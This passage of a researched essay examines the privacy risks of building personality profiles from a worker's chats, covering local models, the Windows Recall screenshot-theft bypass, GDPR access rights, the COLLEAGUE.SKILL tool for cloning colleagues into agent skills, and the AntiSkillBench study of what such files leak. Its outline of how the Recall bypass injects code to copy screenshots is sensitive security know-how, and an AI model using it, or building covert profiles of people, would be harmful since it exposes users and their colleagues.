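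The electricity would cost very little. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 23 watts on an Apple M1 laptop while a local model answered questions, so twenty hours would use just under half a kilowatt-hour.

Participants in the ASPECT study took only about half an hour to install the software, build the profile and fill in the questionnaire. To read an archive as long as Priya's in that time, a system would need to process about 20,000 tokens a second. A hosted service can do this by working on many batches at once. But two nights is not a long wait for something most people would do once or twice a year.

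### Cutting the time

Priya could also shorten the job. The table counts only reading, at 500 tokens a second.

| Method | Tokens read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One scan for each of the 23 facets | 36 million | 20 hours |
| One scan for each of the six dimensions | 9.4 million | 5 hours |
| Read each batch once, save the cache and ask 23 questions | 1.8 million | 1 hour |
| Search first and read 200 passages per facet | 0.6 million | 20 minutes |

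Saving the cache is the most attractive option because the model still handles one facet at a time. The program puts the batch at the start of the prompt and the facet at the end, so the model processes the batch once and reuses the saved cache for each new question. The figure in the table allows 200 tokens per question. Writing the excerpts would take as long as before, so it would become the slowest part of the job.

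Searching the transcripts first is faster still. Priya's would make about 11,700 passages of 100 words each. Zerhoudi and colleagues took 23 seconds to prepare 10,000 passages for searching by meaning on the M1 laptop, and 108 seconds on a basic laptop without a graphics card. After that, each search took a fraction of a second. But searches tend to match subject rather than style, so a search for "humour" might miss Priya's jokes.

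The program could also keep only what Priya said and the remarks around it. If that were 40% of the words, the full set of 23 scans would take eight hours. The model would read much less of what her colleagues said to each other, but it would also miss the long stretches in which Tom led the discussion and she said nothing, leaving it with even less counter-evidence. Samsung's filter has a similar drawback. Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge that dropping repeated entries also removes information about how often things happen.

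A fast local model doesn't help if it misreads people. The best local model that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested included the right answer in 56% of its replies to 147 factual questions, compared with 60% for GPT-4o mini, a small hosted model. Another local model scored 10%. The questions were short and came with the relevant passages, so answering them was easier than recognising a sarcastic remark about green walls. Shang and colleagues tested only o1, so it is unclear how much accuracy ASPECT would lose on a laptop.

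### What the laptop keeps private

The argument for local processing is that other people can have Priya's profile only if they receive it or make it themselves. If the model runs on her laptop and she shares nothing, nobody receives the scores, the excerpts or the model's explanations, and no AI company gets a new copy of Tom's messages.

Processing on the user's own device does not stop other people who have the messages from making the profile themselves. The user's employer could run the same software on its own copy of the messages and would probably get similar scores. A colleague could do the same with any conversations they took part in.

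But neither of them could reproduce what Priya adds. In the ASPECT study, such additions included people's corrections and their own answers to statements such as "I have humiliated someone in front of a crowd". If Priya notes that she was calm about the figures but worried about a scan on Thursday, she adds something that is in no archive. The corrected profile is more accurate and more sensitive than the original, and it exists only where she keeps it. This is the best reason to do the processing on her own device, though supporters of local processing tend to talk about protecting the messages.

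To make even the uncorrected profile, her employer would need a reason to profile her, someone to do the work and, in Europe, a legal basis that it probably doesn't have. A finished profile in her work mailbox removes most of those obstacles. Suppose investigators search the mailboxes of 50 employees in a year, looking for something else. If all 50 have asked a work assistant for a personality profile, the investigators could come across 50 profiles without trying. Without those profiles, they would have to decide to make one, and in most cases they wouldn't.

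These obstacles help, but they depend on other people. The work gets easier as models improve, the law is weaker in most of the US, and a dishonest manager may ignore it. Local processing makes it less likely that someone at work will see a profile of Priya, but it can't rule that out.

### Who gets what

The table shows what each party gains because Priya profiles herself. It leaves out what they could do with copies they already have.

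| | Hosted model, files on her laptop | Model on the employer's servers | Model on a work laptop | Model on her own laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Receives the messages and produces the profile | Gets nothing if the employer runs the model itself | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Vendor of the profiling app | Gets the text if requests pass through its servers | Depends on its contract with the employer | Gets only what the app sends back | Gets only what the app sends back |
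| Employer | Gets nothing if the laptop and account are hers | Can log the messages and the profile | Can probably read the files | Gets nothing |
| Laptop thief | Gets nothing if the disk is encrypted and locked | Gets little unless she downloads the results | Gets nothing if the disk is encrypted and locked | Gets nothing if the disk is encrypted and locked |
| Colleague | Gets nothing | Gets nothing without administrator access | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |

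Local processing creates the risk shown in the thief's row. Before the export, Priya's laptop may have held few of these messages. Now one folder holds ninety days of them, including everything her colleagues wrote. She can reduce this risk by deleting the export as soon as the profile is finished.

A provider can also limit its own access to users' text. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe confidential computing, in which a server processes text inside isolated hardware meant to shut out even the server's operator. The user then has to trust the hardware and whoever set it up.

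### Work laptops and backups

An employer-managed laptop gives Priya much less privacy than one she owns. Her employer's administrators can install software that copies files or records the screen, and they often hold a recovery key for the encrypted disk.

Priya's employer may be able to get the profile without looking at her laptop, even if the whole analysis ran there. Many companies set Windows to copy the Documents and Desktop folders to OneDrive automatically. If Priya runs a model with the Wi-Fi off and saves the profile in Documents, the laptop will upload it when she reconnects. A retention policy may then preserve it after she deletes it.

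Using her own laptop avoids this, although copying work messages to it may break company rules. She would still have to check her backups, since an external drive or personal cloud account could keep the export long after she deleted the original.

Malware is a problem on either machine. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is off or locked, but a malicious program running under Priya's account can usually open whatever she can open.

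### Microsoft Recall

Recall, a Windows 11 feature that runs its analysis on the PC, is the best-known example of how an on-device record can leak. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text and lets the user search the results in ordinary language.

Microsoft announced Windows Recall in 2024 and put it on hold that June. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah had shown that Recall kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database, and had released a tool, TotalRecall, to demonstrate the problem. The screenshots stayed on the PC, but any intruder who got into it could have taken them.

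Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025 with much stronger protection. Recall now encrypts its data and decrypts it inside an enclave, a part of memory that Windows isolates from ordinary programs. Users must identify themselves through Windows Hello, which checks their face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* adds that Recall filters out sensitive details such as passwords and card numbers.

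In 2026 Hagenah found a way around the enclave. To show users their history, Recall passes decrypted screenshots to AIXHost.exe, an ordinary program without the enclave's protection. Hagenah's new tool inserts its own code into that program, waits for the user to sign in to Recall, and then copies the screenshots, the recognised text and other details. The tool needs no administrator rights, and it can fetch some recent screenshots and delete the whole database without any sign-in.

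Hagenah, who praised the encryption and the enclave, reported this to Microsoft on March 6. Microsoft closed the case on April 3 after deciding that Recall was working as designed. It told reporters that the findings "do not represent a bypass of a security boundary". It also noted that sign-ins expire and that Recall limits repeated queries.

Microsoft has a point, because Windows has never done much to protect a user from programs running under that user's own account. As PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* notes, a complete fix would probably mean rebuilding the foundations of the operating system. But Recall makes such a program far more dangerous, because malware that arrives on Priya's laptop today can see what was on her screen weeks ago as well as what she does from now on. A saved personality profile has the same weakness on a smaller scale,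 since it gives an intruder a summary of months of conversation in one short file.

Recall could also undo Priya's precautions. If it is running while she reviews her profile, it will save pictures of the scores and excerpts, and deleting the profile won't delete the pictures. If Tom uses Recall, his laptop will save pictures of her messages. The messaging app Signal, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have added features that stop Recall from capturing their users' screens.

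Recall's future is unclear. Windows Central reports that Microsoft put it under review in 2026 after complaints about security. In September, *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026) reported that Microsoft was dropping the name of the class of PCs for which it had launched Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes Context Vault, an alternative that Microsoft was testing in October. People have to install it themselves and choose what to put in it, and it takes no automatic screenshots. But in November a German report, *Windows 11* (2026), said that Microsoft apparently planned to roll Recall out more widely after making some changes.

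Context Vault's approach would suit a personal profile better, because an intruder would find only what the user had decided to keep. Priya, for example, could leave out the messages about her health.

### Using the profile without handing it over

If Priya makes a profile offline but then pastes it into a hosted assistant to get an email in her style, the provider receives the profile's scores and any excerpts she includes.

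Disguising the profile before sending it to the provider may not help much. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) argues that if a disguised profile still contains enough information to personalise a reply, the provider can use it to answer its own questions about the person. For example, the provider could ask, without Priya knowing, how she would react to a pay cut. Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct the original text from a disguised version.

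Zerhoudi and colleagues are more optimistic about one kind of disguise, in which the laptop converts a search query into a list of numbers and sends only those. In their test with 285 legal and medical queries, none of the 708 sensitive names and details could be recovered from the numbers, while masking them in the text still exposed 61%. The result is encouraging for single searches, but it doesn't answer Salemi's main objection, because a provider that holds a usable profile can query it as often as it likes.

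Salemi's alternative, P³, keeps the profile on the user's device and splits the writing between two models. A large hosted model receives the request but not the profile, and drafts a few tokens at a time. A small model on the device, which has access to the profile, checks the draft. If it rates a token much less likely than the token it rates most likely, it replaces that token and sends the corrected text back for the hosted model to continue. The small model wrote only about 9% of the final tokens.

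On three sets of questions needing personalised answers, P³ achieved 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality of a system that gave the hosted model the whole profile. Simulated attacks recovered only 1.5% to 3.5% more information about the user than from the question alone. Results may differ for emails, which also contain what other people wrote. To draft Priya's reply to Tom, the hosted model would still need Tom's message.

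## Exports and portable profiles under the user's control

All of these methods work only if Priya can get her messages onto her laptop. She can read every conversation she takes part in, but most work systems give the export tools to administrators.

### Getting the messages out

An ordinary Slack member has no export button. The enterprise version of Slack can export all of Priya's own conversations to a file, as she wants, but an owner has to run the export for her. Otherwise she can copy and paste one conversation at a time.

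Teams is similar. Business users can scroll back and copy their chats, but exporting a whole history normally requires the eDiscovery tools, which Priya can't open. An app can also read her chats through her login if her employer lets staff approve such apps. Meeting transcripts are easier to get. The organiser of a Teams meeting can download its transcript, and so can the account holder of most notetaking services, but other people on the call may have to ask for it. Priya would find it easiest to export transcripts of the meetings she ran, and a profile based on those could make her look more dominant than she is.

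Apps can fetch Slack messages too, but in 2025 Slack tightened the limits on apps that companies distribute commercially outside its Marketplace, where Slack reviews apps before listing them. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a new installation of such an app can request messages from a conversation once a minute and receives at most 15 each time. At that rate, fetching 10,000 messages would take at least 11 hours. Replies in threads need separate requests, so fetching them for 1,000 threads would take nearly 17 hours. An app that Priya's employer built for itself can still fetch up to 1,000 messages per request, at 50 or more requests a minute, and would retrieve the same messages and replies in well under an hour.

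A patient user could tolerate the wait, but the terms of use are harder to get around. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) make the Marketplace the only appropriate channel for commercial apps. Dust, an AI company whose product the changes disrupted, says the Marketplace's terms prohibit indexing messages in bulk. A startup that wanted to profile people from ninety days of Slack messages would struggle to satisfy both rules. Priya could write her own script, which Slack would probably treat as an internal app, but an administrator might have to approve it. Slack (2024) had already made explicit that apps may not use its data to train a language model. Priya therefore could not fine-tune a model on her messages, but she could apparently include them in a prompt, as ASPECT does.

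Slack argues that bulk downloads undermine its access controls, such as the membership of a private channel. It instead offers apps the Real-Time Search API, which finds messages without storing them. Slack (2025) announced a limited release that October. Search is better for Tom because it doesn't create a second archive, but it is less useful for a style profile because it matches subject better than style.

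### Asking the employer for a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR gives employees in Europe the right to access the personal data their employer holds about them, including a free first copy. The employer normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

French courts disagree about whether this right covers a whole mailbox. The Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, held in *Arrêt du 18 juin 2025* (2025) that employees may obtain the emails they sent or received at work, including content and details such as times and recipients, unless disclosure would harm other people's rights. The employee in that case wanted the emails to prove he had worked overtime.

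Six months later, the Paris appeal court took a much narrower view. *Courriels professionnels et demandes d'accès aux données personnelles* (2026), a note by the law firm BCLP, reports that the court treated the employee's name and address as the only personal data in an email unless the employee could show otherwise. On this view, an employer doesn't have to copy the mailbox. BCLP favours this reading and points out that the right of access covers data, not necessarily the documents containing it.

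The narrower reading is hard to reconcile with what a model can infer from a message. If software can infer from "I've checked the figures three times" that Priya is conscientious, the sentence contains information about her. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2017, when it held that a candidate's exam answers were personal data because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and thinking. It has also held that people are entitled to extracts or whole documents when they need them to understand their data.

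In March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in *Brillen Rottler* that a company can refuse an abusive request, such as one made only to create grounds for a compensation claim. CMS's *Le droit d'accès aux données à caractère personnel*, a note by another law firm, suggests that employers might use the ruling against staff who are gathering evidence. But it adds that the employer must prove the abuse and can't require a reason before handing over the data. Priya's request comes from curiosity about herself, which doesn't look much like abuse, though an employer might object that she wants the messages for a hobby.

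### What happens to colleagues' words

In France, Priya's employer usually wouldn't have to black out Tom's messages. *Le droit d’accès aux courriels professionnels* (2024), a flowchart from CNIL, the French data protection authority, separates emails the employee sent or received from those that only mention the employee. The employer can't normally cite other people's rights to refuse access to emails the employee sent or received. CMS's *Droit d’accès des salariés à leurs données et aux courriels professionnels* explains that the employee has already seen this information, or should have, so removing names is good practice but not a condition of access.

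If an email contains a trade secret or something unusually private, the employer must try to remove or disguise that part, and may refuse to provide the email only if this doesn't solve the problem. It has more grounds to refuse to provide emails that Priya never received, for example if finding them would mean an intrusive search of other people's mailboxes.

The most private messages may get the least redaction. ActuIA reports that under the CNIL's guidance, an employer may not read emails marked as personal, even to redact details about other people, and must give them to the sender or recipient unredacted. If Tom had written to Priya about his divorce under the heading "personal", she would receive the full message.

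The CNIL's presumption makes sense if Priya only rereads her old mail. It works less well when she gives the mail to a model, because Tom's words may then reach a company that has never seen them. Replacing his name with "Colleague A" would help a little, but a stranger could still learn a lot about Colleague A, and Priya would know exactly who it was.

### Whether anyone must hand over a profile

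If Priya's employer has already profiled her, she can ask for the profile as well. European regulators' guidelines on the right of access cover data that an organisation inferred about someone, so the employer would have to disclose its scores and written conclusions. It might withhold some details of the software as trade secrets. An employer that hasn't profiled her doesn't have to create a profile to answer her request.

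Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, entitles people to receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format, but only data that they "provided". Under regulators' 2017 guidelines, this includes records of a person's activity but not a profile that a company derived from those records. Priya could therefore see the employer's profile under Article 15 but couldn't use Article 20 to demand it as a reusable file for another AI system.

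The right to data portability rarely covers work messages, because it applies only to data that an organisation processes on the basis of consent or a contract with the person. Employers usually keep chats because of a legal duty or their own legitimate interests. An employee would have a stronger claim against a notetaking service that she had signed up for herself.

### A second copy

Whichever route she uses, Priya gets a copy and the original stays where it was. An access request may create two copies, hers and one that whoever prepares the file is likely to keep to show that the employer complied.

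Priya's copy is also not covered by her employer's deletion rules. If the employer deletes chats after three years, her copy can last until she deletes it. When two companies share a Slack channel, each company's retention settings apply only to messages from its own staff. A client that deletes its messages after a month may not know that Priya still has copies.

The employer's security doesn't protect an exported copy. An administrator can cut off Priya's access to Teams on the day she leaves, but not her access to a file on her own laptop. Security staff can often see who opened a record on the company's systems, but they wouldn't know if Priya's brother opened the export at home.

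Many employers forbid staff from copying client information to personal devices. If Priya downloads ninety days of client conversations and resigns a month later, her employer may suspect her of taking them to a competitor. An access request carries less of this risk because the employer supplies the copy, although she would still have to keep client information confidential.

The copy can also become evidence. If a client sues and the legal hold covers personal devices, Priya may have to preserve the export and give it to the lawyers. Deleting it on the planned date, normally a sensible precaution, could then get her into trouble.

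### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

Control over a profile protects Priya only if the profile describes her. COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a free program that became popular in China in spring 2026, gives its users a great deal of control over profiles of other people. It turns someone's messages and documents into a "skill", a folder of instructions that an AI agent can load. The profile is portable because the same folder works in several agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

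The instructions for *colleague.skill* (titanwings, 2026) list the possible inputs: messages from Slack and the Chinese work apps Feishu and DingTalk, WeChat histories, emails, PDFs and screenshots. For Feishu, the user only has to enter a colleague's name once the app has access to the relevant chats, while for Slack an administrator must install a bot. The user can also describe the colleague with tags such as "Perfectionist", "Passive-aggressive" or "Blame-shifter". All these fields are optional, and a description alone is enough to produce a skill. A profile made that way would contain only the user's opinion, presented as analysis.

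*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes two main files. The work file contains procedures, technical standards and rules of thumb, such as checking a design for login and data-exposure problems before less important issues. The persona file contains the person's manner, how they deal with others and any corrections. An agent can load either file or both. In the project's demonstration, a simulated engineer whom the user has tagged as a blame-shifter answers a question about a bug by asking whether the timeline matches and pointing to other changes.

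This separation is the program's best privacy feature. If Tom moved to another team, his successor might need his method for reconciling client figures, but not a simulation of how he avoids blame.

Users correct a skill in ordinary language, for example by typing "he wouldn't say that". When a user corrects the persona, the program records the situation, the wrong behaviour and the right one. It archives each earlier version, which the user can restore, and has a command to delete a skill. When the user adds new material, the program merges it with the existing conclusions without overwriting them, so an early mistake may survive until someone corrects it.

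Someone other than the person profiled can correct a profile. Suppose Priya builds a skill of Tom after an argument and tells it that he would blame the client. The program accepts this as a correction, and Tom can't object because he doesn't know the skill exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode the editor's bias and make disputed evidence look more settled than it is. If Priya later removes an unfair statement about Tom, it stays in the version archived for rollback until she clears that too.

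Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a skill reproduces anyone faithfully or improves anyone's work. The project's web page says their paper includes evaluation results from real-world scenarios, but the paper leaves those questions to future studies. It also calls for explicit participation, voluntary use, and limits on what users collect and how long they keep it. These are good recommendations, but the published steps for creating a skill based on a colleague don't include asking for the colleague's consent. The program has ready-made settings for colleagues, celebrities and relationships, while the paper mentions a setting for profiling oneself only as a possible addition.

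### The reaction in China

City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that the project appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on March 30 and collected more than 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in five days. Its creator, Zhou Tianyi, told Hou (*AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, 2026) that he wanted to preserve the knowledge lost when a co-worker leaves. Many people saw the project as a way of replacing them. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes how it spread as a meme among young workers worried about their jobs.

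The argument grew when a gaming company in Shandong province trained an AI on a former HR specialist's chat logs and documents. The digital version answered routine questions and made spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb". The specialist had agreed to it and found it "kind of fun", but a hashtag about the case trended on the social network Weibo within hours. Users also made skills of bosses, academic supervisors and former partners, and one spin-off, Self.skill, let people profile themselves.

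Fu Jian, a lawyer, warned in City News Service that chat records and work habits are personal information under Chinese law, and that training an AI on them without proper consent could lead to up to seven years in prison. In September, China's top court issued guidelines that prohibit people from using AI to make recognisable replicas of others, including their faces and voices, without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). It is less clear whether a text file that imitates Tom's writing would count.

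Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool that removes the useful knowledge from a document before an employee submits it. When China Daily gave the tool advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific, active scene, it returned a sentence saying that openings can take different forms. The tool might protect a handover document that an employee hasn't submitted yet, but it doesn't affect three years of chats that the employer already has.

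### What a portable profile reveals

A skill needn't contain any of the original messages, so a user may think it is safe to share. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Learn to Be You* with a benchmark called AntiSkillBench. They gave each of 50 fictional people a background, Big Five traits and a communication style. For each person, a language model then wrote 50 questions they might ask an AI assistant and simulated a three-round conversation around each question. The 7,500 dialogue traces counted in the abstract are individual user messages from 2,500 conversations.

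Three methods turned each person's conversations into a skill: a single prompt, a three-stage process, and one based on COLLEAGUE.SKILL. The researchers ran them with GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and took three measurements:

- Skill coverage is the share of the person's characteristics that a judge, also a language model, found in the skill file.
- Question accuracy is the share of questions about the person that an agent using the skill answered correctly.
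- Vocabulary gain measures how far the skill makes an agent use the person's typical phrases.

The formula for vocabulary gain compares three versions of the agent:

gain = (with skill − with no profile) ÷ (with full profile − with no profile)

If an agent used 10% of someone's typical phrases with no profile, 30% with the skill and 50% with the full description, the gain would be 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

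The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 and the single-prompt method. The last column shows coverage after a defence rewrote the user's messages in neutral language.

| | Skill coverage | Question accuracy | Vocabulary gain | Coverage after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 2.4% | 29.4% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Background | 58.0% | 43.6% | 29.2% | 53.5% |
| Personality | 75.7% | 49.3% | 36.4% | 70.0% |
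| Communication | 92.0% | 75.5% | 87.3% | 67.1% |
| Overall | 63.6% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 51.7% |

Overall coverage ranged from 55% to 66% across all models and methods. These totals depend heavily on the choice of questions, because nine of the 24 characteristics for each person concerned communication. If the four categories in the table counted equally, coverage would be 57% instead of 63.6%.

The oddest results are for demographic details. Only 2.4% of these were in the skill files, but agents answered 29.4% of the questions about them correctly. The agents may have inferred someone's age or gender from the rest of the file, or guessed well. Xiang and colleagues don't report how an agent without a skill file would have done on the same questions, so the benchmark can't distinguish inference from guessing.

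A real work message would probably reveal less than one of the fictional questions, because the instructions for writing those questions required each characteristic to show in at least five of the 50 and gave the characters habitual phrases. One character, a television critic, often starts sentences with "What's interesting is". The impersonation test counted phrases and didn't measure whether anyone would be fooled, so a vocabulary gain of 87.3% doesn't mean that 87% of Priya's colleagues would think she had written the message.

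The critic's skill file illustrates the risk more clearly than the percentages do, because anyone who received it would have a summary of her without seeing any of the original conversations. The file lists her specialty, her habit of asking for a stricter second draft, her likely age and a possible connection with Seattle. It also includes confidence ratings for some of these conclusions.

Collecting fewer messages didn't help much. In a smaller test with five characters, skills made from a tenth of the conversations had 50.0% coverage, compared with 63.3% for skills made from all of them.

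### How well the defences worked

Rewriting the messages lowered the vocabulary gain for communication from 87.3% to 6.5%, so the agent mostly stopped sounding like the person. But it barely affected personality coverage, which was still 70%. If Priya wanted an assistant that writes in her style, rewriting her messages would serve her poorly, because it would remove most of that style and leave the personality profile largely intact.

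Another defence added false details at the end of each conversation, such as a claim to work in the petrochemical industry. It was weaker, lowering overall coverage from 63.6% to 58.8%. With the other two methods, it slightly increased the overall vocabulary gain. An employee could hardly use it at work, because colleagues would notice that her stated profession kept changing.

The researchers also tried a watermark, which can show later that someone made a skill from the messages without permission, though it doesn't hide anything. The user adds a strange habit to their messages, such as a short note about their mood whenever they ask the assistant to check a number. If the habit turns up in a skill, the user knows the skill came from their messages. With GPT-5.4, the watermark was detectable in 96% to 100% of skills made by the single-prompt and three-stage methods. It remained in at most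 40% of skills made by the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method, and agents using those skills never displayed it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, at least 90% of skills from every method kept the watermark.

### Limiting the export and the profile

Priya could instead export only her own messages, an option the benchmark didn't test. In the thread about the client figures, this would remove the message in which Tom hopes her week will be easier than the last one, which is the best evidence of a health problem. The model would also have to infer what she was answering. As a compromise, a program on her laptop could replace each of Tom's messages with a neutral note such as "colleague asks about Thursday". Her own messages can still expose him, for example if she wrote that she was covering for him while he was in hospital.

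She could also store the scores without quotations. A file that contains only "preciseness: 4, humour: 3" reveals nothing about Tom and very little about clients, though it still describes Priya, as the critic's file shows. Written conclusions can name other people even without quoting them, so she should delete "Relies on Tom for reassurance" along with the quotation behind it.

Expiry dates would deal with facts that stop being true. Priya's "Not free on Thursday mornings" should expire at the end of March, and habits that depend on her job should expire when she changes jobs. An expiry date works only if the software enforces it, though. If Priya has loaded the profile into an assistant that saves its own memories, deleting the original file won't delete what the assistant saved.

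Separate profiles for separate purposes would limit what each recipient learns. An email assistant needs a description of the user's short, informal writing style, and a calendar assistant needs her free times, but neither needs her score for worrying. AntiSkillBench offers a little support for this idea. With GPT-5.4, the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method, which concentrates on character and manner, captured 20.5% of people's background details, while the single prompt captured 58.0%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was smaller, at 45.0% and 56.0%. A narrower purpose may therefore keep out some irrelevant facts, but not reliably. Anyone who obtains all the files can also recombine them.

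### Quotations as evidence

Deleting quotations protects colleagues but makes the profile harder to check. ASPECT's participants found mistakes such as misread sarcasm because they could see the excerpts. If Priya's file contains only "worrying: 5", she can't tell whether the score came from her anxieties, her job or something Tom said near her microphone.

Paraphrasing the excerpts is a poor compromise. "Priya complained to Tom about the schedule" still identifies Tom, and if a paraphrase misrepresents a joke, the only surviving record is wrong.

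It would be better to keep the quotations while the user reviews her profile, then delete them and save only her corrected scores. She could also save the date and conversation behind each score, so that she can look up the original in Teams if she doubts a score later. These references show whom she talked to and when, but not what anyone said. They stop working when her employer deletes the messages or she leaves the company. The evidence will be old by then, so she could set the scores to expire at the same time.

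This solution works only if Priya doesn't need to prove anything to anyone else. If she wants to show a manager that a profile is wrong, the quotations may be her best evidence, and she should keep the few that matter rather than the whole export.

### The same ninety days, handled twice

Suppose Priya is careless. She uses an unapproved app to copy ninety days of chats and transcripts to her own laptop, which backs up to a personal cloud account. She uploads everything to a hosted model and gets a profile full of quotations. Then she loads the profile into an email assistant and a meeting assistant from different companies, and posts it in the team channel because she thinks it's funny.

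Now suppose she is careful. She gets permission and asks the IT department for only the conversations she took part in. She excludes the folder from her backups, replaces her colleagues' messages with neutral notes and runs a model offline. After checking the scores against the excerpts, she deletes the excerpts and the export. She keeps one file about her writing style, which expires in a year, and one about her availability, which expires in March.

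| Copy | After careless handling | After careful handling |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the employer's archive, including Tom's mailbox | Remain | Remain |
| IT department's copy of the export | Never existed | Remains until IT deletes it |
| Export on Priya's laptop | Remains | Deleted |
| Export in her cloud backup | Remains | Never existed |
| Messages in the model provider's logs | May remain for 30 days or longer | Never existed |
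| Profile with quotations | On her laptop, in her backup, with two companies and in the team channel | Deleted |
| Scores without quotations | No separate copy | Two files on her laptop, until they expire |

The careful version still leaves every original message with the employer and, unlike the careless version, adds a copy in the IT department. But no new company receives Tom's words, and the files Priya keeps don't quote him.

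If she regrets the careless version, she can delete the files from her laptop and her backup. She would have to ask the two assistant companies and the model provider to delete their copies, and hope that none of her colleagues had saved the profile. She could also delete her post from the team channel, but if the employer keeps channel posts for three years, investigators could still find the post and the quotations in it.
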